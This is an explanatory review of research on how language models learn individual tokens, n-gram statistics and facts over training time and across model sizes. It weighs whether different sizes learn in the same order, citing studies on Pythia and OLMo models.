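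The frequency result agrees with Chang and colleagues. The context result doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs. The number of preceding tokens added almost nothing in their regression, but that number measures how much context is available, not how much a model needs. A token can have 100 tokens before it and still be predictable from the last two.

These averages don't separate the three properties. Code might come late because its tokens are rarer, because they depend on text further back, or because code is hard in some other way. A regression like Chang and colleagues' would help separate these explanations. The domains differ much less in how learning happens than in when it happens. The median drop in loss is between 0.79 and 0.86 in all seven groups that Wang and colleagues compared, and the average drop has almost exactly the same shape in each.

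A median drop of about 0.8 is fairly modest. With natural logarithms, the probability of the correct token a little more than doubles. For many tokens, the fitted learning time therefore marks the middle of a partial improvement rather than the moment when a model goes from being unable to predict the token to predicting it well.

Learning times are also useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues used a 290M model to estimate them for a billion candidate tokens, then gave more weight to passages with many tokens that the model would normally learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they continued training from step 2,000 on this new mix, validation loss fell 11% faster than on the original mix. Learning times from one run can therefore predict which data will be useful later in a run of the same size. This result doesn't show that a small model's learning times would help choose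 data for a large one, and trying that would be a more direct practical test of Claim A.

### Model size in place of training time

Wang and colleagues did more than 110 training runs, 60 of them to compare model sizes. For these 60, they trained models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, adjusting the architecture and training settings to get near-optimal results at each size. They measured size by the computation a model uses per token, which ranged from 0.42 billion to 5 billion operations.

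They then fitted the same S-shaped curve as before to each token's loss, but with model size on the horizontal axis instead of training steps. The center of the curve, which marks the token's learning point, is now a model size. If a token's loss is high in the 400M model, low in the 6B model and halfway between at around 2B, its learning point is about 2B. In a similar analysis with 50 runs of a 290M model, the horizontal axis was the total amount of training data, from 1 billion to 35 billion tokens.

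On all three axes, Wang and colleagues found that most learning points come early and a long tail comes late. They also found that the distribution of learning points was enough to reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. Their approximation is

L′(a) ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(a − τ) dτ

where a is a position on the axis, such as a training step or a model size, and L′(a) is how fast the average loss is falling there. The function p(τ) is the density of tokens whose learning point is τ, and g is the average shape of a single token's drop. In words, the average loss falls fastest where the most tokens have their learning points. The reconstruction also worked well for a 19M model with several combinations of training data and tokenizer, with an R² between 0.96 and 0.99.

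The formula can't show that larger models learn additional tokens in the same order that a single model learns them during training, because p(τ) gives only the number of tokens with each learning point, not which tokens they are.

Suppose the 1.5B model learns token x at step 10,000 and token y at step 40,000. In the size comparison, one of the two has its learning point at 500M parameters and the other at 3B. The orders agree if x is the one at 500M and are reversed if x is the one at 3B. Both cases have one learning point at 500M and one at 3B, so p(τ) is the same. If the two drops in loss have similar shapes, the average loss curve is also almost the same. This holds for any number of tokens, so the aggregate curves could match perfectly even if the orders were completely unrelated.

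Correlating each token's rank in training time with its rank in model size would show how closely the two orders agree. A high correlation would mean that the tokens a 1.5B model learns late are also the ones that only larger models learn from a fixed amount of text. Wang and colleagues don't report this correlation. Their only test of whether two learning orders agree compared two training mixtures at a single model size, using synthetic arithmetic problems, and gave a correlation of 0.87.

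They have released the loss curves of a million tokens from the 1.5B run, which would provide the training-time half of the comparison. The other half would need losses for the same tokens from the models of different sizes. Those losses would also allow a test of Claim B, by showing whether each token's loss increases from one size to the next. Several seeds at some sizes would show how many increases to expect by chance.

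### The comparison that is still missing

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have correlated the learning times of individual tokens between model sizes. The closest work, by Liu and colleagues, ranked tasks rather than tokens. Across 36 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.86 with a fixed accuracy threshold and 0.53 with a relative one.

Only six of the 36 model pairs behind those averages compare two sizes from the same family, so the averages mostly don't measure the effect of size. The nine models in the study are three sizes of OLMo 2 (1B, 7B and 13B), three of Pythia (410M, 1.4B and 12B), and three 7B models with other training data. Liu and colleagues also left out Pythia models below 410M because they performed poorly, but the extra seeds are most informative at those sizes. A task score combines many predictions, so two models could learn tasks in the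 same order while differing on individual tokens.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports similar three-phase curves for Pythia and Olmo 3 models on tests of morphology, the structure of words. These curves are also averages over many test items, so the models could have similar curves without learning the same items first.

Totals match especially closely in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), which counts how many of the same 300 facts Pythia models had learned at different points in training. At equal held-out loss, the counts for the 70M and 160M models differed by a median of 2.1 facts. But similar counts don't show that the models had learned the same facts. Two models that each learned 150 of the 300 facts independently and at random would have identical counts but only about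 75 facts in common.

A direct test could use existing models, since Pythia and PolyPythias together provide ten runs of each size up to 410M. Michaelov and colleagues calculated word probabilities at 20 checkpoints per run. Researchers could do the same for a large set of tokens at all 154 checkpoints, apply a fixed threshold, and compare learning times between sizes. Ten runs at each of two sizes give 90 pairs with different seeds, and comparing only those pairs would prevent a shared data order from inflating the result.

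Frequency accounts for 76% of the variation in Chang and colleagues' ages of acquisition, which are averages over five runs. A single run is noisier, so if the noise is independent between runs, frequency should account for about 67% of the variation in one run. Two runs that shared only the effect of frequency would then have a correlation of about 0.67. The actual runs had a correlation of 0.84.

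A correlation of 0.7 between a 70M and a 410M model could therefore be due almost entirely to frequency. With the effect of frequency removed, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.5 between two of Chang and colleagues' runs, which is a reasonable first guess for any two small models of the same size.

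## N-gram statistics: from single-word frequency to longer sequences

Word frequency predicts when a model learns a token, and for a short time early in training it also describes nearly everything the model predicts. The model gives each word a probability roughly equal to the word's share of the training text, whatever the context. Its predictions then resemble those of a bigram model, which uses only the previous word, and later those of models that use the previous two, three and four words. Researchers have found this progression in every model size they have tested, from 14M to 12B parameters, but as a pattern in averages over thousands of words.

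### Comparing a model with word counts

An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it followed the same n − 1 words in a corpus. The table gives the probability of two possible next words after "She poured him a cup of", using invented counts for a corpus of 1 billion words.

| Prediction based on | "tea" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency alone (unigram) | 50,000 / 1 billion = 0.00005 | 50 million / 1 billion = 0.05 |
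| "of" (bigram) | 15,000 / 30 million = 0.0005 | 7.5 million / 30 million = 0.25 |
| "him a cup of" (5-gram) | 120 / 400 = 0.3 | 0 / 400, so 0.00008 after backoff |

If the next word is "tea", a language model that matches the unigram prediction has a loss of 9.9 on it. Matching the bigram prediction gives a loss of 7.6, and matching the 5-gram prediction gives 1.2.

The sequence "him a cup of the" never occurs in this corpus, so simple counting would give "the" a probability of zero and an infinite loss. Backoff avoids this by using a shorter context. Michaelov and colleagues used a version called Stupid Backoff, which multiplies the estimate by 0.4 each time it drops a word:

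p(w | previous n − 1 words) = count(those words followed by w) / count(those words), if the full sequence occurs

p(w | previous n − 1 words) = 0.4 · p(w | previous n − 2 words), if it doesn't

In the example, "a cup of" occurs 40,000 times and "a cup of the" 8 times, so the estimate is 0.4 × 8/40,000, or 0.00008. These estimates don't add up to 1 over all possible words, so they aren't true probabilities, but on large corpora they work about as well as more careful methods.

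Backoff makes n-gram predictions of different lengths overlap. When a 5-gram is missing from the corpus, its estimate is a scaled-down version of a shorter n-gram's estimate, so a language model that matches the predictions of one length will partly match those of the other. Predictions also overlap without backoff, because common words tend to be likely in many contexts. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), the models' predictions moved closer to the bigram distribution while the models were still learning word frequencies. A separate bigram stage became visible only when the predictions started to move away from the unigram distribution while still approaching the bigram one.

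### Successive peaks, from one word to five

Michaelov and colleagues took 77,999 English sentences from a web collection, cut each off at a random word from the fifth onward, and recorded the probability that models assigned to that word. They left out any sentence beginning that appeared in the models' training data. They tested 1,418 model instances, each a checkpoint from one training run. The models were ten sizes of Pythia from 14M to 12B, two sizes of Open-GPT2, and the three Parc architectures. The n-gram counts came from each model's own training corpus, either the Pile or OpenWebText.

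For each instance, they correlated the model's log probabilities with the n-gram log probabilities. In every model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by those with bigrams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams. Chang and colleagues had already found this sequence in their five 124M runs. The larger study also found it across model sizes and in models that aren't transformers. As the models' predictions move closer to the longer n-grams, they move away from the shorter ones.

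By the end of training, small models correlate with 5-grams about as strongly as large ones do, but they also keep a stronger correlation with word frequency. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, found the same effect of size when they tested eight fully trained Pythia models on 15,155 words used as metaphors. The rank correlation between a word's loss and its rarity fell as models got larger, ranging from 0.61 to 0.40. In the 70M model, this correlation peaked at 0.95 at step 128 during training, then settled at about 0.60.

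Because the n-gram estimates overlap, separate correlations can't show how much each one contributes. Michaelov and colleagues therefore used a linear regression to predict each model's log-probabilities from three properties at once:

- the word's unigram log-probability
- its 5-gram log-probability
- its similarity in meaning to the preceding words

They measured similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. "Tea", for example, would be closer to "poured" and "cup" than "gravel" would. They also put all the variables on a common scale so that the coefficients could be compared. The coefficients changed in three phases:

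- **Phase 1:** The unigram coefficient rises steeply from about zero, and the similarity coefficient rises too. The 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
- **Phase 2:** The unigram coefficient falls and the 5-gram coefficient rises sharply.
- **Phase 3:** All the coefficients change more slowly and begin to level off.

Every model goes through these phases in this order, but the steps at which they begin vary with model size. In small models, the unigram coefficient falls less and the 5-gram coefficient rises less. The unigram coefficient doesn't reach zero even in the large models, so they too give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justify.

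The order of the training data can't explain this agreement between sizes, because the PolyPythias runs each used a different order and their curves were almost identical. The results also barely changed when Michaelov and colleagues used n-gram counts from the corpus that a model hadn't trained on. The phases therefore seem to depend on broad regularities of English text, which any large sample would contain.

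### What the regression leaves unexplained

The regression fits best when the unigram coefficient peaks, explaining between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. This percentage then drops sharply as the unigram coefficient falls. It levels off in models below about 500M parameters and falls furthest in the largest Pythia models, but stays above 50% even in those. It is below 50% only at the start of training, during the first 128 steps for the 14M model, the first 64 for the 31M model and the first 32 for all the others.

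A good fit is therefore a sign of an immature model. The largest models are also the ones that do better on standard benchmarks during the last phase, while their fit worsens. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models' predictions reflect more complex cues. That is plausible, but the unexplained part of the predictions could also reflect other things.

Larger models probably predict better than smaller ones partly because they use information from more than four words back, but long contexts can't be the whole explanation. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024), larger models still predicted more accurately when all models were limited to nine tokens of context. Their advantage on rare words came partly from stronger associations between nearby words.

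The regression is also linear, with the same three coefficients for every word. A model might follow the 5-gram counts closely after a common phrase and rely on word frequency after an unusual one. No single set of coefficients would capture that, even though the model would be using only n-gram statistics. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best n-gram rule, chosen separately for each token, matched the model's top prediction for 68% to 79% of tokens, depending on the dataset. Some of the behavior that the regression doesn't explain in large models could therefore come from a more flexible use of the same statistics.

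Izzo (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that EleutherAI trained the two largest Pythia models, 6.9B and 12B, with incorrect settings for their initial weights, which makes them harder to compare with the smaller ones.

Some abilities appear only in large models, even when all sizes share the same early stages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked four sizes of OLMo 2 on a task of comparing two entities. In all four, answers first depended on how frequent the entities were and then on their position. The 13B model went on to learn the correct method after about 1 trillion training tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion, but the 1B and 7B models never did. The frequency stage appears only in each model's earliest checkpoint, so the evidence for that stage is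 limited.

### Whether large models lose the simpler statistics

A weaker correlation with word frequency could mean that a large model has lost information about word frequency, or that it still has this information but usually relies on better predictors. Losing the information would count against Claim B (nested sets).

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models from 14M to 12B on artificial text. They sampled sequences of 2,049 tokens at random, either from the Pile's unigram frequencies or from its bigram frequencies. In such text, no other information about the next token exists. A model's average loss therefore splits neatly into two parts:

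average loss = entropy of the source + KL divergence of the model's predictions from the source

The entropy is fixed, at 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram text and 2.04 for the bigram text, so any change in the loss is a change in how far the model is from the n-gram distribution. This is a stricter test than a correlation, which can miss differences in confidence.

On both kinds of text, the loss reached a low point between about steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then started to fall again. At every model size, the low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. This matches the first two peaks that Michaelov and colleagues later found. Belrose and colleagues also directly measured the divergence between Pythia's predictions and the n-gram distributions. Michaelov and colleagues describe those results as similar to their own.

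Belrose and colleagues retrained the 14M and 70M models with a longer warmup of 14,300 steps to check whether the rising learning rate early in training produced this pattern. The longer warmup had no consistent effect on the overall shape of the curves, and changing the seed made very little difference.

The later fall in loss has another cause, in-context learning. After step 8,000, the 12B model's loss on bigram text became lower toward the end of each sequence than near the beginning. Fixed statistics would work equally well at every position, so the model must have been adjusting its predictions to the text it had already processed. In-context learning appearing after bigram learning is consistent with earlier studies, cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), in which induction heads, the parts of a model that copy patterns from earlier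 in a text, also emerged after bigram learning.

Late in training, the smaller models' loss on this artificial text rose again, while any rise in the larger models' loss was too small to be sure of. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have enough capacity to keep the early statistics as they learn more sophisticated ones. This can be reconciled with the finding that small models stay closer to word frequency, because the two tests use different text. Large models depart from word frequency in real sentences, where they have better evidence, but they are better than small models at returning to it in random text, where they have no other evidence.

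Izzo reached a similar result without artificial text or backoff. He took about 84,000 strings of various lengths from the Pile and compared Pythia's predictions after each string with the exact proportions of tokens that followed it in the Pile. The two were almost identical for a fifth of the strings, but many others had large mismatches. Agreement generally improved with model size and training. When the input is a single token, the exact proportions are the bigram distribution. On these inputs, the larger models' predictions moved moderately closer to the bigram distribution throughout training, even while their predictions in full sentences were moving away from it.

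### Bigram circuits inside the models

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) also provides evidence from inside the models, by searching for the smallest set of parameters that makes bigram predictions on its own. Chang and Bergen froze a trained model and learned a mask that sets most of its parameters to zero, using a training objective that favors matching the bigram distribution and keeping few parameters. The mask left intact the embeddings, which convert tokens to and from the model's internal representation. The table shows how strongly the token losses of each full model and its best subnetwork correlate with those of a bigram model.

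| Pythia size | Full model | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |

Larger models make predictions that resemble bigrams less, but better bigram predictions can be extracted from them. At every model size, the correlation between the extracted predictions and bigrams stops improving at about 10 million parameters. That is roughly half of the 70M model's parameters outside its embeddings, but only about 1% of the 1B model's. If bigram prediction takes about the same number of parameters at every size, large models have far more left for everything else, which may be why their full predictions resemble bigrams less.

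In the 1B model, the subnetwork matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to them. The subnetwork was still present at the end of training, but it needed more parameters to match bigrams as closely. With 500,000 parameters, the correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end.

Finding such a subnetwork is fairly weak evidence by itself, because the search can also produce one from a randomly initialized model, especially one with trained embeddings. Better evidence is that performance dropped drastically when Chang and Bergen removed the subnetwork from fully trained models. The subnetwork was mostly in the same place at each model size, with the largest share of its parameters in the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

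These findings fit Claim B, at least for bigrams. They don't prove it for individual tokens, because a large model that still has bigram information could give a particular token a lower probability than a small model does.

### Why shared stages don't imply a shared token order

How much the n-gram results reveal about individual words depends on the fit of the regression. Suppose that two models have the same coefficients and that the regression explains the same proportion R² of the variation in each. The correlation between their log-probabilities is then

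r = R² + (1 − R²) · ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the parts that the regression doesn't explain. At the best fit, R² is 0.98, so r is at least 0.96 even if the unexplained parts are exact opposites. Two such models must give very similar relative probabilities to individual words. When R² is 0.5, r could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The unigram peak is thus evidence about individual words as well as averages, and it supports Claim A (the same order) for the little that models learn at that point. Only a dozen or so words and punctuation marks each make up more than 1% of English text, so a model that predicts from frequency alone gives almost every token a probability below 0.01 and, with a fixed threshold of 0.1, counts as having learned essentially nothing.

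Most tokens cross such a threshold later, when the regression gives much less information about which tokens they are. Two models with matching correlations, like two with matching average loss curves, can then learn in opposite orders. For example, one could move from unigram to 5-gram predictions for nouns first, and the other for verbs first.

Real models of the same size agree much more than this. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. In the 124M runs of Chang and colleagues, token losses had a correlation above 0.95 between runs after step 1,000. The correlation was highest when the models matched word frequency and lowest as they approached the 5-gram stage, which suggests that what models learn beyond bigrams varies more between runs.

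Even so, the ages of acquisition in those runs agreed less closely, at 0.84, so a high correlation at each step doesn't guarantee an equally close match in learning order.

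## Facts: which are learned first, and which small models never learn

A model can complete some facts correctly from n-gram counts alone. If "Curie was born in Warsaw" appears often enough in the training text, the four words before "Warsaw" make it likely. But texts word the same fact in many ways, and a model that has learned where Curie was born should also complete sentences that its training data never contained. Model size makes a large difference too, because a small model may never learn facts that a large one learns from the same text.

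If a small model hasn't learned a fact by the end of training, it might learn the fact with more training, or it might never learn it however long it trains. In the first case, it could still learn facts in the same order as a larger model. In the second, the fact is relevant to Claim B (nested sets) but not to Claim A (the same order).

### Preferring the right answer and producing it

To test a fact at a checkpoint, researchers give the model an opening such as "Marie Curie was born in the city of" and score what it predicts next. One score, the margin, is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Another, recall accuracy, counts the fact as known only if the model produces the right answer, normally by choosing the most probable token at each step.

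The invented example below uses Krakow as the wrong answer for the margin, but for most of training the model gives the highest probability to Paris, where Curie worked.

| Step | Warsaw | Krakow | Paris | Margin over Krakow | Recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 1.4 | No |
| 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 2.3 | No |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 3.0 | Yes |

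The model learns the fact by step 4,000 when measured by margin with a threshold of 1, but only by step 64,000 when measured by recall. If training had stopped at step 16,000, the fact would count as learned by margin but not by recall. The margin also depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison, and against Paris it is still only 0.5 at step 64,000.

The margin can also favor the right answer when a model hasn't learned the fact. A model that predicts from word frequency alone prefers a common city to a rare one after any opening, so it passes whenever the right answer is the more common word. Conversely, a model that has learned the fact can fail a recall test by getting the last token of a long answer wrong or by not following a question-and-answer format.

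### Forecasting facts from corpus counts

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a September 2026 preprint by Dario Picozzi, defines a fact's acquisition time as the first checkpoint after which its margin stays above a fixed threshold. Picozzi measures this time in doublings, so step 8,000 is one doubling later than step 4,000.

He calculated similar margins from the training corpus by comparing the unigram, bigram and trigram statistics of the right and wrong answers. For each model size, he fitted a formula that predicts the model's margin from these three numbers, then applied it without refitting to new facts whose openings did not occur in the first set.

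| | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | 178 | 178 | 300 |
| Variation in margins explained (R²) | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| Agreement on whether the model acquires the fact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.807 |
| Timing error, in doublings | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Timing error if every fact gets the same time | 1.04 | 2.20 | 0.98 |
| Timing error with shuffled labels | 2.02 | 2.56 | 2.34 |

The timing errors are medians, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.7 at 70M and 1.9 at the other two sizes. At 410M, the forecasts are barely better than giving every fact the same acquisition time. The high R² at that size is consistent with this because R² also reflects how strongly the model favors each answer, which a formula can predict well without predicting when the preference begins.

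In the 70M and 160M models, the formula's weights shift during training from single-word frequency to longer sequences. By the end, the trigram weight is 2.7 to 4.9 times the unigram weight. Early in training, the margins therefore depend partly on how common the answer is overall, as the n-gram stages would suggest.

The results suggest that corpus counts influence which answers a model prefers at all three sizes, which would favor a shared learning order. But Picozzi fitted each size separately, and neither the main text nor the supplementary note on acquisition times gives a fact-by-fact rank correlation between sizes. The closest figure is a "membership sign agreement" of 0.92 to 0.93 between the 70M and 160M models, which appears to mean that they agree on whether they have acquired a fact over 90% of the time.

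If so, it is better evidence about individual facts than the matching totals described earlier, but it covers which facts the models learn, not the order in which they learn them. The figure also depends on how many facts the models acquire, since two models that each acquired 90% of the facts independently and at random would agree on 82% of them. And it doesn't show whether the larger model is the one that knows the facts on which they disagree, which Claim B requires. The preprint has a single author and covers only small models, so it would be useful to replicate it independently and to test larger models.

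### When quiz answers start to follow frequency

In the same model family, Biderman and colleagues found that small models' accuracy barely varied with how often a fact had appeared in training. They tested recall on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, with four solved examples in each prompt. At each checkpoint, they counted how often the main entities in each question and its answer had appeared together in a training sequence so far. They then compared average accuracy between groups of questions with different counts.

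In the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to rise with the count only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. In the smaller models, this relationship was largely absent even at the end of training. All the models were from the Pythia set trained on data without near-duplicates, which starts repeating after 207 billion tokens. Step 65,000 comes at about 136 billion tokens, so the change happened during the first pass.

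The two findings are compatible if small models develop preferences but still can't answer correctly. In the invented example, corpus counts could predict the margin over Krakow at step 4,000, while accuracy would be zero for both common and rare facts. Accuracy can't rise with frequency when it is close to zero for every fact. The tests also used different facts and prompts, so the choice of measure may not fully explain why the findings differ.

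In a related test on arithmetic, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did poorly even late in training and with up to 16 solved examples. Biderman and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to learn the task at all, no matter how often the numbers appeared in the training text.

The comparison is almost uninformative about Claim B because small models have near-zero accuracy, and the few facts they know could easily be among the many that larger models know. On Claim A, the results show that large models are more accurate on frequent facts, but not whether small models learn facts in the same order. A margin test on the same TriviaQA questions would be more informative about the small models.

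### How many mentions a relation takes

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted mentions directly in the pretraining data of two models from OLMo, the Allen Institute's predecessor to OLMo 2. The models have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers analyzed relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, rather than individual facts.

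When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it represents Davis as a vector in one of its middle layers. Many operations later, it produces another vector from which it predicts "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear transformation could replace all those operations for every subject in a relation:

o ≈ W · s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject, o is the vector that yields the answer, and W and b are the same for the whole relation. They estimated W and b from eight examples, then used the transformation to edit the model's vector for a subject, for instance to make it predict that Davis plays the guitar. The causality score is the proportion of such edits that work, and they treated a score above 0.9 as nearly perfect.

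They did this for 25 relations at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in a training sequence. Whatever the stage of training, scores were reliably high when the average count was above about 1,000 for OLMo 7B and about 4,000 for OLMo 1B. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI trained on the Pile.

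If these counts work as thresholds, both OLMo sizes form good linear representations of relations in order of frequency, but the 1B model needs four times as many tokens as the 7B model. For example, if a relation's pairs appear together 4,000 times on average in 2 trillion tokens, spread evenly, the 7B model would reach its threshold at 500 billion tokens and the 1B model at 2 trillion. If they appear only 2,000 times, the 7B model would reach its threshold at 1 trillion tokens. The 1B model would not reach its threshold by the end of the 2 trillion tokens, but it would by 4 trillion if training continued. Both Claim A and Claim B would then hold for relations.

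Merullo and colleagues are more cautious, saying that three models aren't enough to establish an effect of size. Some relations also had good linear representations at lower counts. The scores correlated strongly with recall accuracy but don't give an order for the individual facts within a relation.

A model can also learn a fact in one language from text in another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows recall in several languages through the training of OLMo-7B. Recall improves early and depends mainly on how frequent a fact is, whatever the language. But the model also recalls some rare facts in other languages because it has learned them in English, especially facts that involve named entities. It learns these facts earlier than their frequency in one language would predict. The study covers only one model size, so it can't show whether smaller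 models transfer the same facts. If they transfer fewer, they would learn these facts in a different order from large models.

### What a model gains from one mention

Counts from existing corpora can't isolate the effect of a single mention, so Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added passages about fictional people, places and institutions to the training data. They resumed training OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. In one version of the experiment, the model trained on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, the passage was paraphrased each time, and in the third, the model trained on it only once.

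They tested each passage with 15 sentences, for a total of 1,800. Of the 15, five repeated sentences from the passage, five reworded those sentences, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. After every training step, they recorded the log-probability of a short phrase at the end of each test sentence.

The log-probability rose soon after each exposure and then fell back, but the gains built up over repeated exposures. The rise was largest for exact sentences and smallest for combined information. Identical repetition raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot faster, so both led to similar levels after 2,000 steps.

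The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model in every version, but neither gained more at later checkpoints than at earlier ones. This fits the lower threshold for OLMo 7B in Merullo and colleagues' counts, and suggests that a model's size affects how many mentions it needs to learn a fact much more than its stage of training does. One exception is the 1B model at its first checkpoint, where its log-probabilities were unstable. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that models may need a certain amount of training before they can learn facts reliably, and that smaller models may need more.

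Forgetting can prevent a small model from ever learning a fact that it would otherwise learn late. In a simple mathematical model, each mention adds a fixed amount to a fact's log-probability, and 80% of the accumulated gain survives until the next mention. If a large language model gains 1 per mention, its total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If a small one gains 0.5, its total levels off at 2.5. If learning the fact requires a total gain of 3, the large model learns it at the fifth mention and the small model never does.

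If the fact appears twice as often, the small model has half as long to forget it between mentions and keeps about 89% of the gain. Its total then levels off at 4.7, so it learns the fact too. This simple calculation exaggerates how cleanly gains level off, because the forgetting that Chang, Park and colleagues measured follows a power law, not a fixed percentage per interval. But they use the same competition between gains and forgetting to explain why models are poor at rare facts.

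Their experiments support the idea that small and large models both learn frequent facts more readily and that larger models have an advantage, consistent with Claims A and B. However, they averaged over passages and gave every fact in a given version the same number of exposures, so the results don't show which facts either model would learn first.

### A plateau before recall

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models entirely on artificial biographies to follow recall from the start of training. Each person had six randomly assigned attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The main model was a transformer with 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings. For each person, the researchers reserved some sentence templates for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by reproducing a training sentence.

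Learning happened in three phases:

- In a very short first phase, the model learned how common each attribute value was, such as how many people were born in Shanghai.
- Its loss on the attributes then stayed level for some time. The level matched the best possible loss for a model with no information about individual people.
- Finally, the model began to connect particular people with their attributes, and recall accuracy rose from near zero.

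The same phases appeared with other model sizes, learning rates and architectures, which suggests that models of different sizes go through the broad stages of learning in the same order. The phases resemble the progression from predictions based on word frequency to more specific ones.

The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so the plateau ends after a roughly constant number of appearances per person. If training stops during the plateau, the model will appear to have learned no facts, although it only needs more training.

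Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model develops attention patterns that connect a person's name to the position where it must predict the attribute. To test this, they retrained a model from scratch while replacing its attention patterns with those from a checkpoint of an earlier run. The new model learned without a plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier run's plateau. When they came from roughly the first 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with untrained patterns, probably because attention at that point focused on the type of attribute rather than the name.

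When some people appeared more often than others in the training data, the plateau was shorter. Its length depended on the most frequent people, while the speed of learning afterward depended mainly on the least frequent. The model probably learns frequent facts first and develops mechanisms that it then uses to learn rare ones. If this happens at every size, models would learn even facts with little in common in a shared order, but Zucchet and colleagues didn't compare the order of individual people between sizes.

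### Facts that longer training doesn't bring

When models train only on biographies, the facts don't compete with other text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) added this competition in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by mixing artificial biographies with a large collection of educational web pages. They trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted a fact as learned if the model reproduced it exactly.

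When 320,000 biographies made up a fixed share of the training data, models below a certain size recalled almost nothing after 32 billion training tokens. Just above that size, accuracy jumped to more than 60%. The critical size was lower when biographies made up more of the data. For a model of fixed size, accuracy jumped in a similar way as the share of biographies increased. A 70M model recalled almost nothing at shares of up to 25%, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. A 410M model trained with 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero at shares of up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%.

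Gu and colleagues found jumps in validation loss as well as in accuracy. Exact-match accuracy can jump even when a model improves gradually, because it gives no credit for partial progress, but loss does reflect such progress. To check whether the 70M model just needed more time to learn the missing facts, they trained it for 16 times as long with biographies making up 20% of the training text. Accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. In the original runs with a 40% share, accuracy was rising after about 400 appearances per biography. How often a fact appeared relative to other text therefore mattered much more than how many times it appeared in total.

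Training time also grew much more than proportionally as facts became scarcer. At shares above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the steps the 70M model needed to reach a given accuracy. At 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential fit to the higher shares predicted. In practice, whether a model learns a fact late or never depends on how long it can be trained.

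#### Why the change is abrupt

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a competition for limited capacity. They treat a fully trained model as able to store M bits of information, and assume that it divides them between facts and web text in whatever way gives the lowest average loss. If it spends m bits on facts, its loss is

L(m) = r · p · (H − m) + (1 − r) · F(M − m)

up to a constant. Here r is the share of biographical text, p is how often each fact comes up within that text, H is the number of bits needed to store every fact, and F is the lowest loss on web text for a given number of bits.

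Each extra bit of capacity used for facts lowers the loss by the same amount, r · p. Each extra bit used for web text lowers it by less than the one before, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. A small model does best by using all its capacity for web text. Once a model is large enough that an extra bit lowers the loss more when used for facts, all further capacity goes to facts until it has stored every one. This explains why a model can fail to learn the biographies even when it has enough capacity to hold them all. It also explains why models trained only on facts of equal frequency show no jump, and instead learn a number of facts proportional to their capacity.

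If web-text loss falls with capacity as M^(−α), a fact needs a minimum frequency of

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

for the model to learn it. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups of different frequencies, which together made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, they looked for the most frequent group on which accuracy fell below 80%. They estimated α at 0.283 from the web-text loss, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

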